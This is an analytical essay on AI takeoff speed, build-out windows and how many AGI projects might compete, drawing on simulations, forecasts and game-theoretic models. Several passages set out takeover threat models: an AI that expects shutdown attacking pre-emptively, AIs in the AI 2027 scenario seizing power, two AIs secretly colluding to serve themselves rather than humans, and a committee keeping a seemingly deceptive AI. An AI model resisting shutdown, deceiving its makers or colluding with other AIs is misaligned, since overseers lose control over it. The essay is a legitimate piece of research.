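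Kokotajlo described a faster route in his 2025 exchange with Davidson. Superintelligences in a data centre would first make themselves far more intelligent and work out the theory. They would then pay perhaps thousands of laboratories around the world to run, in parallel, only the experiments that ruled out the most designs. He put the chance that this could succeed in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5. Kokotajlo's main argument was that nuclear weapons and mobile phones would have sounded just as unlikely to people a few decades earlier. That is a good reason not to dismiss the idea, but it gives little support for the three-month figure, since people took years to develop both.

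Even a three-month window is longer than the lags between the top American companies today. If one follower stayed two weeks behind the leader and another stayed six weeks behind, the first would have superintelligence eleven weeks before the leader finished its build-out, and the second seven weeks before. They might still lose, because if the machines doubled every day, a two-week lead would give the leader about 16,000 times as many as its closest rival.

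### How long experiments take

The main argument against such a shortcut is that experiments take time, however clever the experimenter. Luuk (2026) tested this argument with a simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Each run gives an agent 100 ideas that might improve its technology. Some are known from the start, and the agent can test others only after confirming the ideas they build on. Whether an idea helps depends on which others the agent has already adopted. In five of the six scenarios, Luuk adds "noise", ideas that never help.

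At each step the agent picks the best available idea with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. β is 0.1 for a regular agent, 0.9 for a superintelligent one and 1 for a perfect one. Two weaker agents choose almost entirely at random. A test takes 1 unit of time in digital work and 100 in physical work, regardless of which agent runs it. Luuk ran all five agents through each scenario 100 times, for a total of 3,000 runs, and measured how long they took to find every improvement they could.

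If r is the share of available ideas that would help, the agent's chance of picking a helpful one is

β + (1 − β)r

When half the ideas help, the superintelligent agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the regular one 55 per cent, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. When one idea in a hundred helps, it is 8.3 times as fast. The ratio can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

| Scenario | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Perfect agent's time | Speed-up, regular to superintelligent |
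|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no noise | 22 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times |
| 70% known, three noise ideas per real one | 98 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, 10% known, nine noise ideas per real one | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| The same, with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, 10% known, nine noise ideas per real one | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
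| The same, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

Intelligence brings a large speed-up only where the search is large and noisy. The superintelligent agent takes about the same time in both of the first two rows, but its advantage grows in the second because the regular agent wastes more tests. The speed-up is largest in physical work, yet the superintelligent agent still needs over 90 times as long there as in digital work.

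The ninefold limit depends on the assumption that the regular agent has a β of 0.1. Compared with an agent whose β is 0.009, the superintelligent agent is up to 55 times as fast, and the simulation doesn't show which β is closer to a human scientist's.

The minimum time matters more for the build-out window. The perfect agent's 902 units amount to about nine tests, one after another. These would take 27 days at three days each, nine months at a month each, or nine years at a year each. Of these, only the three-day tests would let a leader finish before a rival three months behind reached superintelligence. The number nine comes from the simulation's settings, and nobody knows how many successive tests nanotechnology would need.

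If the time experiments take limits progress, a follower with slightly worse AI falls only a little further behind. In the physical scenario, the superintelligent agent takes about 9 per cent longer than the perfect one. If each test takes a month, that would add about three weeks to the follower's existing lag.

Luuk argues that scientists accept even a brilliant theory only after testing it, in answer to the objection that better theory needs fewer experiments. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when one depends on another's result. A new method that tests many ideas at once would need testing before anyone could rely on it.

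Luuk's simulation can't settle this, because every improvement in it needs its own test and every test in a scenario takes the same basic time. Luuk acknowledges that it leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, and better instruments that would make later tests faster. Theory has sometimes replaced a test in practice. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having exploded one of that design before, because its physicists were confident that it would work. But they already had careful measurements of how uranium behaves, and producing the uranium took enormous new factories.

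Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, gives medicine as an example of slow testing. Making a new compound takes days to weeks, testing its toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Much of that time is spent watching for harm in living bodies, which a developer of industrial machines could partly avoid. Three months therefore seems possible, but only if theory rules out most of the designs that would fail and the remaining tests are few and quick.

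### Stopping rivals and using what exists

A leader that can't find a technical shortcut could try to keep others from arriving. Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, estimates that five other actors will have the capability to destroy the world two years after the leader does. In a 2021 discussion he put the next project between three months and two years behind. He expects AI to improve itself very fast, but he thinks the first developer might have to hold its system back because it couldn't make a more powerful version safe. Meanwhile other companies would reach the same point, and intelligence services would steal copies of the code.

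Hanson expected followers to be at least as close. Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* quotes him saying he finds it hard to see how the first project to copy a human brain into software could be much more than a year ahead. He thought the leader might need months or years to win over regulators and customers, and he didn't think it could take over the world unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about what the leader could do before the others arrived than about when they would arrive.

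Kokotajlo expects the leader to use that time against its rivals. If its superintelligence predicted that a competitor would catch up in six months, it would look for weapons or political manoeuvres to slow the competitor down. He thinks a company might do this even to another company in the same country. For example, it could persuade the government to pool the nation's computing power to beat China, with its own managers in charge and its own AI running on most of the chips. This would officially be a merger, but the other companies would lose their hardware.

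A rival still arrives inside the window if

L + delay < W

where the delay is how long the leader holds it up. If W is one year, a leader can shut out a rival three months behind by delaying it for nine months. If W is 4.5 years, it needs a delay of more than four years, and it has to do the same to every other rival. Obstruction therefore works best when the window is already short, or when a few months' delay gives the leader time to find a shortcut.

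The leader might also gain control before it has built much. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that an AI needs some offensive ability that is better than the defences against it, but doesn't need to be vastly better than humans at everything. Where attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one crucial field might be enough, because defenders have to stop every attack. An AI that cared about the people now alive would need more skill, since it couldn't use the most destructive methods.

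Sotala also describes a limit on such attacks. An AI that runs on electricity from power stations staffed by people can't destroy the society that staffs them without losing its power supply, unless it can rebuild what it needs. A leader with no industry of its own would therefore have to choose attacks that hit its opponents and spare its suppliers. A commenter on Sotala's post pointed out that this limit weakens as people automate more of the economy. Even before then, an AI that expected humans to shut it down might attack without being sure it could survive alone, because waiting would be worse.

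The same limit applies to a leader that relies on money and hired labour. It might dominate for a time without building any robots, but it would need its workers, suppliers and government to keep cooperating until its own industry was large enough.

Luuk argues that the power to act often matters more than intelligence. An autocrat of ordinary ability can do enormous harm because he controls an army and a budget. Similarly, an AI's influence depends on which systems it can use and which actions people have authorised. In the digital scenario, adding mandatory waits at ten important steps means the superintelligent agent takes almost five times as long, while the regular agent takes only 1.6 times as long. This is because the superintelligent agent wastes so little time on bad ideas that waiting takes up most of its total time.

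This result supports requiring independent approval for important actions, but the simulated agents can't trick an official or get round a lock. Luuk accepts that purely digital systems without a separate physical check could be taken over quickly. How soon a leader could take control of existing infrastructure therefore depends on how well its owners have protected it.

### Nuclear deterrence

Any attempt at world domination also has to deal with countries that have nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy, who had raised this objection with Davidson, developed it with his Carnegie colleague Nikita Lalwani in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025. They argue that a country's safety depends on its second-strike capability, its ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. To remove that capability, an attacker would have to destroy every weapon, cut the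 country's leadership off from its forces, or shoot down whatever it launched.

Each of these has to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99 per cent each, it would miss at least one submarine about one time in ten. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. The attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real target, so its leaders would have to risk their country on an AI's untested prediction that the attack would work. Defenders can add to the attacker's uncertainty cheaply with decoys and camouflage.

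Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI gives one side new abilities faster than the other can adapt. A fast takeoff could make a deterrent that was safe one year unsafe the next, at least for a time. Rivals would find it especially hard to notice if a state got better at analysing data it already collects. They would see a huge missile-defence system or a network of sensors across the ocean, and would have time to respond. But even if AI could design all this, armed forces would need time to test it and change their plans.

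The visible methods also need a lot of industry, so a leader that relied on them would have to wait for much of its build-out. To cut the window short, it would need software that could find weapons or disrupt communications using existing equipment. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider communications networks the more plausible weakness, though the attacker still couldn't be certain of success.

Nuclear threats are believable when a state's territory or the survival of its regime is at stake, but a government is much less likely to risk nuclear war because someone has hacked an AI company or cut off its supply of chips. A nuclear-armed country could therefore keep its political independence while the leader in AGI prevented its developers from ever reaching AGI themselves.

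### When governments step in

Governments could change the number of independent projects even if no AI company attacked another. The next table shows a hypothetical case with six developers, four American and two Chinese, that would all reach AGI inside the window with their own models and chips if governments didn't intervene. Companies under one government's command count as one independent project.

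| What governments do | Projects that reach AGI | Independent projects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| The US takes command of its four developers but keeps them separate | 6 | 3 |
| The US merges its four developers | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries merge their developers | 2 | 2 |
| Export controls leave the Chinese developers dependent on chips rented from the leader | 6 | 4 |
| Export controls delay the Chinese developers beyond the window | 4 | 4 |
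| Both countries join a single project | 1 | 1 |
| A treaty or threats of sabotage keep everyone below AGI | 0 | 0 |

Nationalisation looks likely if one company gets far ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company is less likely than a government to turn AGI into world power, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. Forethought expects the government to intervene eventually, which could result in a hastily organised state project with no foreign partners.

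A merger might also leave foreign rivals further behind, since four equal companies that pooled their chips would have four times the computing power of any one of them. But if merging took three months and disrupted research, a rival three months behind could catch up in that time.

Export controls matter most in a short window. A country that loses access to foreign chips needs at least two and a half years to build a new chip plant, by Sytsma's estimates, and longer if it also has to develop the chipmaking machines. If the window lasted only a year, its developers would have to use the chips they already had, rent others or buy smuggled ones. The country could build its own supply in a ten-year window, and the controls would have given it a strong reason to do so.

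Treaties have the opposite problem, because they get harder to maintain over time. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that if all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay AGI until weaker actors could build it. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, then in four years a group with an eightieth of the leading developers' current computing power could do what those developers can do today. A lasting treaty would therefore have to cover ever smaller computers, or also slow research on algorithms.

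Threats of sabotage might achieve a pause without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids aggressively for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper argues that sabotage is easy enough that this system already exists among the AI superpowers.

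*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that this could be the default outcome. A state might threaten sabotage because it fears that a rival will gain an advantage or lose control of its AI. If the threats were credible, countries would police themselves and nobody would have to carry out the sabotage. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had a similar purpose, since those defences might have undermined nuclear deterrence.

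The threats work only if rivals notice a project in time. They can spot a new data centre by satellite, but a better algorithm may leave no visible sign. If the leader needs three months to become dominant and its rivals need four to detect the attempt, agree on a response and act, deterrence fails. A build-out lasting years would give rivals many more chances to notice and respond, so nanotechnology or a fast software route would threaten deterrence more than an army of robots would.

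Sabotage that was carried out but didn't stop AI development would change the order of arrival:

new lag = old lag + delay to the follower − delay to the leader

If a follower is three months behind and its government sets the leader back by five months, the follower is two months ahead. The former leader's government then has a strong reason to retaliate, and the two governments could go on delaying each other's projects while a third country's developers caught up.

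Threats could also increase the number of states with AGI. Forethought points out that other countries might threaten war, or withhold parts essential for making chips, unless the leader gave them its model weights. A country with the weights and enough chips of its own would be independent at first, but it would need its own research to keep up with later versions.

Such threats would be less effective against a coalition of governments, which would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer rivals outside. Forethought thinks that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project could in effect become a world government. It warns that excluded countries might respond by stealing the weights, cutting corners on safety or attacking. To make this less likely, it proposes giving those countries large benefits and credible guarantees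 of their sovereignty.

Inside a coalition, control would depend on votes. Forethought suggests giving larger countries more votes but fixing the numbers in advance, because a country could otherwise gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. It also suggests that the first arrangement expire after a set number of years. A member that lost a vote would still have a share in the project, but it couldn't run the AGI as it wished unless it had a copy of the weights and the chips to run them.

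## What do fast and slow takeoff each predict, and does the number of projects change the speed?

A shortage of computing power could slow AI progress, while factory construction and regulation could slow AI's effect on the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats these as separate bottlenecks, and either could be severe without the other. "Fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" can therefore each describe several scenarios.

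Suppose a leader reaches AGI in January 2028, and three followers reach it 3, 6 and 24 months later. Each follower starts with as many factories as the leader and repeats the leader's path after that lag. The table compares four such scenarios, with made-up durations. Its last three columns give the leader's physical output as a multiple of each follower's when the build-out window closes. The last row starts ten years later, because nobody could fill the world with robots by 2028.

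| World | Leader's AGI | Leader's superintelligence | Window closes | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and industry both take months | Jan 2028 | July 2028 | Oct 2028 | 90 times | 90 times | Too late |
| Software takes months, industry takes years | Jan 2028 | July 2028 | Jan 2035 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Both take years | Jan 2028 | Jan 2032 | Jan 2038 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
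| Software takes years, robots already widespread | Jan 2038 | Jan 2042 | July 2039 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | Too late |

### Software and industry both take months

The leader has superintelligence within six months and learns to double its physical output every two weeks. By October 2028 its output is about 90 times what it was in July. Both followers reach AGI inside the build-out window, but neither catches up. The one three months behind gets superintelligence in October, too late to build anything with it. The one six months behind has had AGI since July and needs another three months to reach superintelligence.

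This result depends much more on the speed of industry than on the speed of software. If the software stage took two years instead of six months, the follower three months behind would still reach superintelligence just as the leader became dominant. The follower 24 months behind would reach AGI three months before that, so there would be one more AGI project but still no serious competitor. If industry took two years instead of three months, the follower three months behind would have superintelligence for 21 of those 24 months.

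Output that doubles every two weeks is far beyond what Binder expects of robots using known methods. This world probably requires something like nanotechnology.

### Software takes months and industry takes years

The leader reaches superintelligence in July 2028, and its software then levels off. Its first automated factories open in January 2031. Output doubles once a year for three years and twice in the fourth. All three followers have superintelligence by July 2030, before anyone has opened an automated factory.

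The two closest followers stay competitive. By the time the window closes, the third follower has had equally good AI for four and a half years, but the leader produces eight times as much because its factories opened two years earlier. If the third follower opened its first factories a year sooner, as a country that builds at China's speed might, the leader would produce only four times as much.

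The followers are relying on the leader's software to level off and on the leader doing nothing decisive before they catch up. From July to October 2028 the leader is the only project with superintelligence. If it can use those three months to sabotage its rivals or win over their suppliers, the long build-out won't protect the followers.

### Both take years

AI takes four years to go from AGI to superintelligence. The first automated factories open in January 2033, and output then doubles once a year until January 2038. Even the follower 24 months behind reaches AGI eight years before the window closes. If effective compute doubles every six months, the leader has sixteen times as much as this follower until the leader's software levels off, but only twice as much as the follower six months behind.

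These figures assume steady growth and constant lags for ten years. Constant lags are hard to believe, since the gaps between today's developers change within weeks. In ten years a follower could overtake the leader, and a company that doesn't exist yet could overtake both. A slow takeoff therefore makes it much harder to predict which project will be ahead at the end.

### Robots are already widespread when AGI arrives

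In this scenario, by January 2038 robots do most of the routine work in factories, mines and building sites but still need human engineers and planners. The leader takes six months to put its AGI in charge of its robots and another year to double its output. The window closes in July 2039, two and a half years before superintelligence. The follower 24 months behind reaches AGI six months after the window closes, even though software is improving slowly.

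The outcome depends on who owns the robots. If the follower six months behind started with three times as many robots as the leader, it would have about twice the leader's output by July 2039, so the leader wouldn't be dominant. The owner of the most robots might well be Chinese. One commenter on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that about 85 per cent of humanoid robots are sold in China, although schools and researchers account for most of the demand there.

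Another commenter expects mass production of robots to begin before AGI makes them profitable, because investors and governments will pay for an industry they consider strategically important. The post's author replied that AI data centres also existed before ChatGPT, but spending on them didn't reach a trillion dollars a year until several years after AI had become profitable to use. If robots follow that pattern, some will exist when AGI arrives, but too few to shorten the window much.

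### Where published forecasts put the delay

*AI 2027* is one of the scenarios where software progress takes months and industrial growth takes years, though its industry grows quickly. In the ending where the race continues, the leading company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. By the end of 2028, special economic zones in America and China are producing a million robots a month. Denain and Rivière would expect roughly that output after three years of wartime growth, but the scenario reaches it within a year of superintelligence. A fully independent robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with humans makes it grow faster. The AIs take over in mid-2030, two and a half years after superintelligence.

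A follower arrives well inside that window. The Chinese project, DeepCent, is two to three months behind and has a mildly superhuman AI by early 2028, partly because it stole an earlier model from the leader. The American AI never defeats the Chinese one. Both countries build up huge arsenals, and then the two AIs secretly agree to build a joint successor that serves them instead of humans. Two projects survive a very fast software takeoff in this scenario, and it ends with a single AI because the two AIs strike a bargain. The trailing American companies, about six months behind in July 2027, have no comparable influence on the outcome.

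*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* attributes the delay to slow learning and limited computing power. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building its successors. The post expects AI to reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people but to acquire deep new skills only when somebody trains the next model, which takes weeks to months. Training needs a lot of computation, so smarter AI doesn't speed it up much. Chip supply would also grow more slowly from about 2028, and much more slowly from 2032, as manufacturers run short of the machines that print chips.

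| Stage | Dates in the post |
|---|---|
| AI automates the building of new models | 2028–2032 |
| Robots become useful for most work | 2030–2034 |
| Automated industry matches human industry | 2034–2039 |
| Automated industry has increased computing power a thousandfold | 2044–2050 |

Training would then take a thousandth of the time, and AI would soon find whatever inventions superintelligence requires. The author offers these dates as an upper bound, assuming nobody finds a better method sooner, and gives a 50 per cent chance of takeoff by 2032.

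On the slow path, all three followers arrive with more than a decade to spare. But the software explosion at the end would happen in an economy that robots already run. A project with a lead of a few months in 2047 wouldn't have to wait for its first factories, so that lead could matter again. The long wait would protect followers only if they had built comparable industries by then.

Cotra's essay in Planned Obsolescence leaves open whether takeoff will be fast or slow. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the world. The fast view she describes places the delay in the software explosion, while the slow view places it in automating the physical work behind AI. On the slow view, people outside the AI companies would see signs of that automation before AI had fully taken over science. Someone who expects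 AGI in 2028 could hold either view.

She also points out that people with the shortest timelines often use "AGI" to mean a less capable system. This definition starts the takeoff earlier, so it makes the takeoff longer without changing what happens. If one forecaster starts counting when an AI can do most office work, and another starts two years later, when an AI can replace any scientist, the first will report a window two years longer.

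*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, gives a roughly even chance that better software will lead to ever faster improvements in software, until the process levels off. It expects the industrial explosion to start gradually in either case, because people would have to help build the first advanced robots. The result would be the world of fast software and slow industry if the software loop occurs, and the world in which both take years if it doesn't.

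Even the slower takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. According to the paper, a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not. At that pace, leads of 3, 6 and 24 months are worth about 2.5, 5 and 20 years of progress at today's rate. Kokotajlo thought a 30-year lead had sometimes been enough to defeat the whole world, and even the largest of these leads falls short of that. But these figures are averages, and a lead would be worth more in fields such as mathematics and software, where AI can work without slow experiments.

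Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, is also uncertain about takeoff speed. He put the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence at 30 per cent in under a year and 60 per cent in under three years, which leaves 40 per cent for a software takeoff of three years or more. The project's model had given him 43 per cent for under three years. He raised that figure mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy, which could restart a stalled software explosion.

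A long window therefore doesn't by itself imply a slow takeoff. In *AI 2027*, software goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, while the build-out takes years. Nor does a slow takeoff imply a long window, because widespread robots can make the window short even if software improves slowly. A long window implies a slow takeoff only if "takeoff" means growth in physical output, or if software can't advance without new chips and factories.

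### Why rivals might speed each other up

The speed of takeoff affects how many projects arrive, but the number of projects could also affect the speed. A developer with close rivals has a reason to put more of its computing power into research and less into safety or paying customers. In *AI 2027*, for example, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that seems to be deceiving its makers, after opponents of a pause warn that the Chinese project is only two months behind.

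*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this pressure. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to customers. Takeoff is again the period from an automated coder to AI that surpasses top experts, and each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does.

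A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. With a head start of one year, its odds against a rival are 2.5 times as good. But a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, and going slower gives safety research more time to reduce that danger. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

reduction in hazard from the delay ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the share of value a lab loses by waiting a month (0.25 per cent), κ is the advantage from a month's head start (0.075) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (a half). For three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, no lab could gain on another, and a month's delay would be worthwhile for any reduction above 0.25 per cent.

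| | Takeoff when labs race | Takeoff under a common rule | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 18 months | 69 months | 75% | 6% |
| Slower version | 36 months | 84 months | 75% | 4% |

The 18 and 36 months are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers both numbers only as an example. Gan then chooses κ so that the three racing labs spend half their computing power on research. The model estimates how much longer the same labs would take if they stopped competing, which is about four years in both versions. It can't show that racing would produce an 18-month takeoff, because it assumes that length.

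The common rule gets those four years by nearly stopping capability research, which falls to 0.06 per cent of computing power in the main version. Meanwhile, the labs' computing power grows almost 3,000-fold. It's unclear who would pay for all those chips if the AI models barely improved. If racing is what attracts the money, ending the race would also slow the growth of computing power, and takeoff would last even longer than the model predicts.

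### Dividing the chips

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, so adding labs never leaves less for the others. Two racing labs take 27.7 months, three take 18, and four or five take 14.6. In the short run, though, the world can't make many more chips, so a new lab has to outbid other buyers for them.

The model's equations also allow a rough calculation for labs that split a fixed supply of computing power equal to what the three original labs had.

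| Number of labs | Each lab has its own computing power | Labs divide a fixed supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 months | 69 months |
| 2 | 28 months | 28 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 15 months | 16 months |
| 5 | 15 months | 17 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 18 months |

If the supply of chips is fixed, adding a fourth lab still speeds up takeoff because it makes every lab race harder. Beyond four, the labs are already devoting as much as they can to research, so each additional lab only slows takeoff by leaving the others with fewer chips, and takeoff with six labs takes about as long as with three.

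The turning point depends on an odd feature of the model. With four or more labs, each spends 95 per cent of its computing power on capability research and 5 per cent on safety, leaving nothing for customers. The model ignores revenue, which real labs need to pay for chips. If real labs had to cap research at a lower share, dividing the chips would begin to slow takeoff with fewer labs. Duplicated experiments and thinly spread talent, which the model also omits, would have the same effect.

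*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms speeds up the industry as a whole, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. In the paper's model, firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

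In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Competition could therefore also speed up takeoff if it persuades investors to spend more in total. At first the extra spending would mostly raise the price of existing chips, but over several years it would pay for new chip plants. Competition could therefore split the existing supply of computing power among more projects if takeoff lasts months, but increase the total supply if it lasts years.

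A merger would speed up takeoff by pooling computing power but slow it by removing competition. If three labs merged and still spent half their computing power on research, Gan's equations give a takeoff of about 12.5 months instead of 18. But without rivals, the merged lab would choose to take 69 months. A foreign rival could restore the reason to hurry. In *AI 2027*, American officials draw up plans to give other companies' data centres to the leading company, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent while it raced China. A national merger of this kind could produce a faster takeoff than either several competing companies or a single project with no rival.

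### Agreed pauses

A leader two years ahead could pause for a year on its own, but one only two months ahead would need its rivals to pause too. Close competition therefore makes an agreement more necessary, and each additional project makes one harder to negotiate and verify.

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint delays the others only slightly. If one of three labs almost stops its research, the other two cut research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. By the model's formula, they would then finish in about 20 months instead of 18. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They find that a believable promise by one firm to go slower should lead its competitors to slow down too. Neither model accounts for the difficulty of proving that a lab has kept its promise.

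Binding limits could slow takeoff more. The AI Futures Project suggests that American companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. That leaves 5 per cent for making AI more capable, and the group assumes that the safety research would accidentally add as much progress as another 5 per cent. By Gan's formula, a combined research share of 10 per cent would stretch an 18-month takeoff to about 28 months. An agreement between countries could cause a much longer delay. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that in his group's scenario *AI 2040*, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. He presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

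Some people in the industry want such limits. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In September, six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House that covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan does not expect the accord to slow the race.

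Sharing discoveries could slow labs much as an agreement would. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs in Gan's model would take 69 months, the same as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and omit some findings, which would bring back some of the race. Published findings would also help foreign developers, whom the model leaves out.

### Why many projects don't prove a slow takeoff

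A slow takeoff gives followers time to arrive, so it tends to produce many projects. But many projects don't imply a slow takeoff, because they can also arrive during a fast one if the developers are close together in progress. If five developers are each a week behind the next, all five will have AGI within a month of the first, and a two-month takeoff will include them all.

Once many projects exist, they don't necessarily make takeoff slow either. They might speed one another up, divide the chips or agree to wait, and we can't tell which from the number of projects. In Gan's model, five labs finish in less than 15 months if they race and in almost six years if they follow a common rule.
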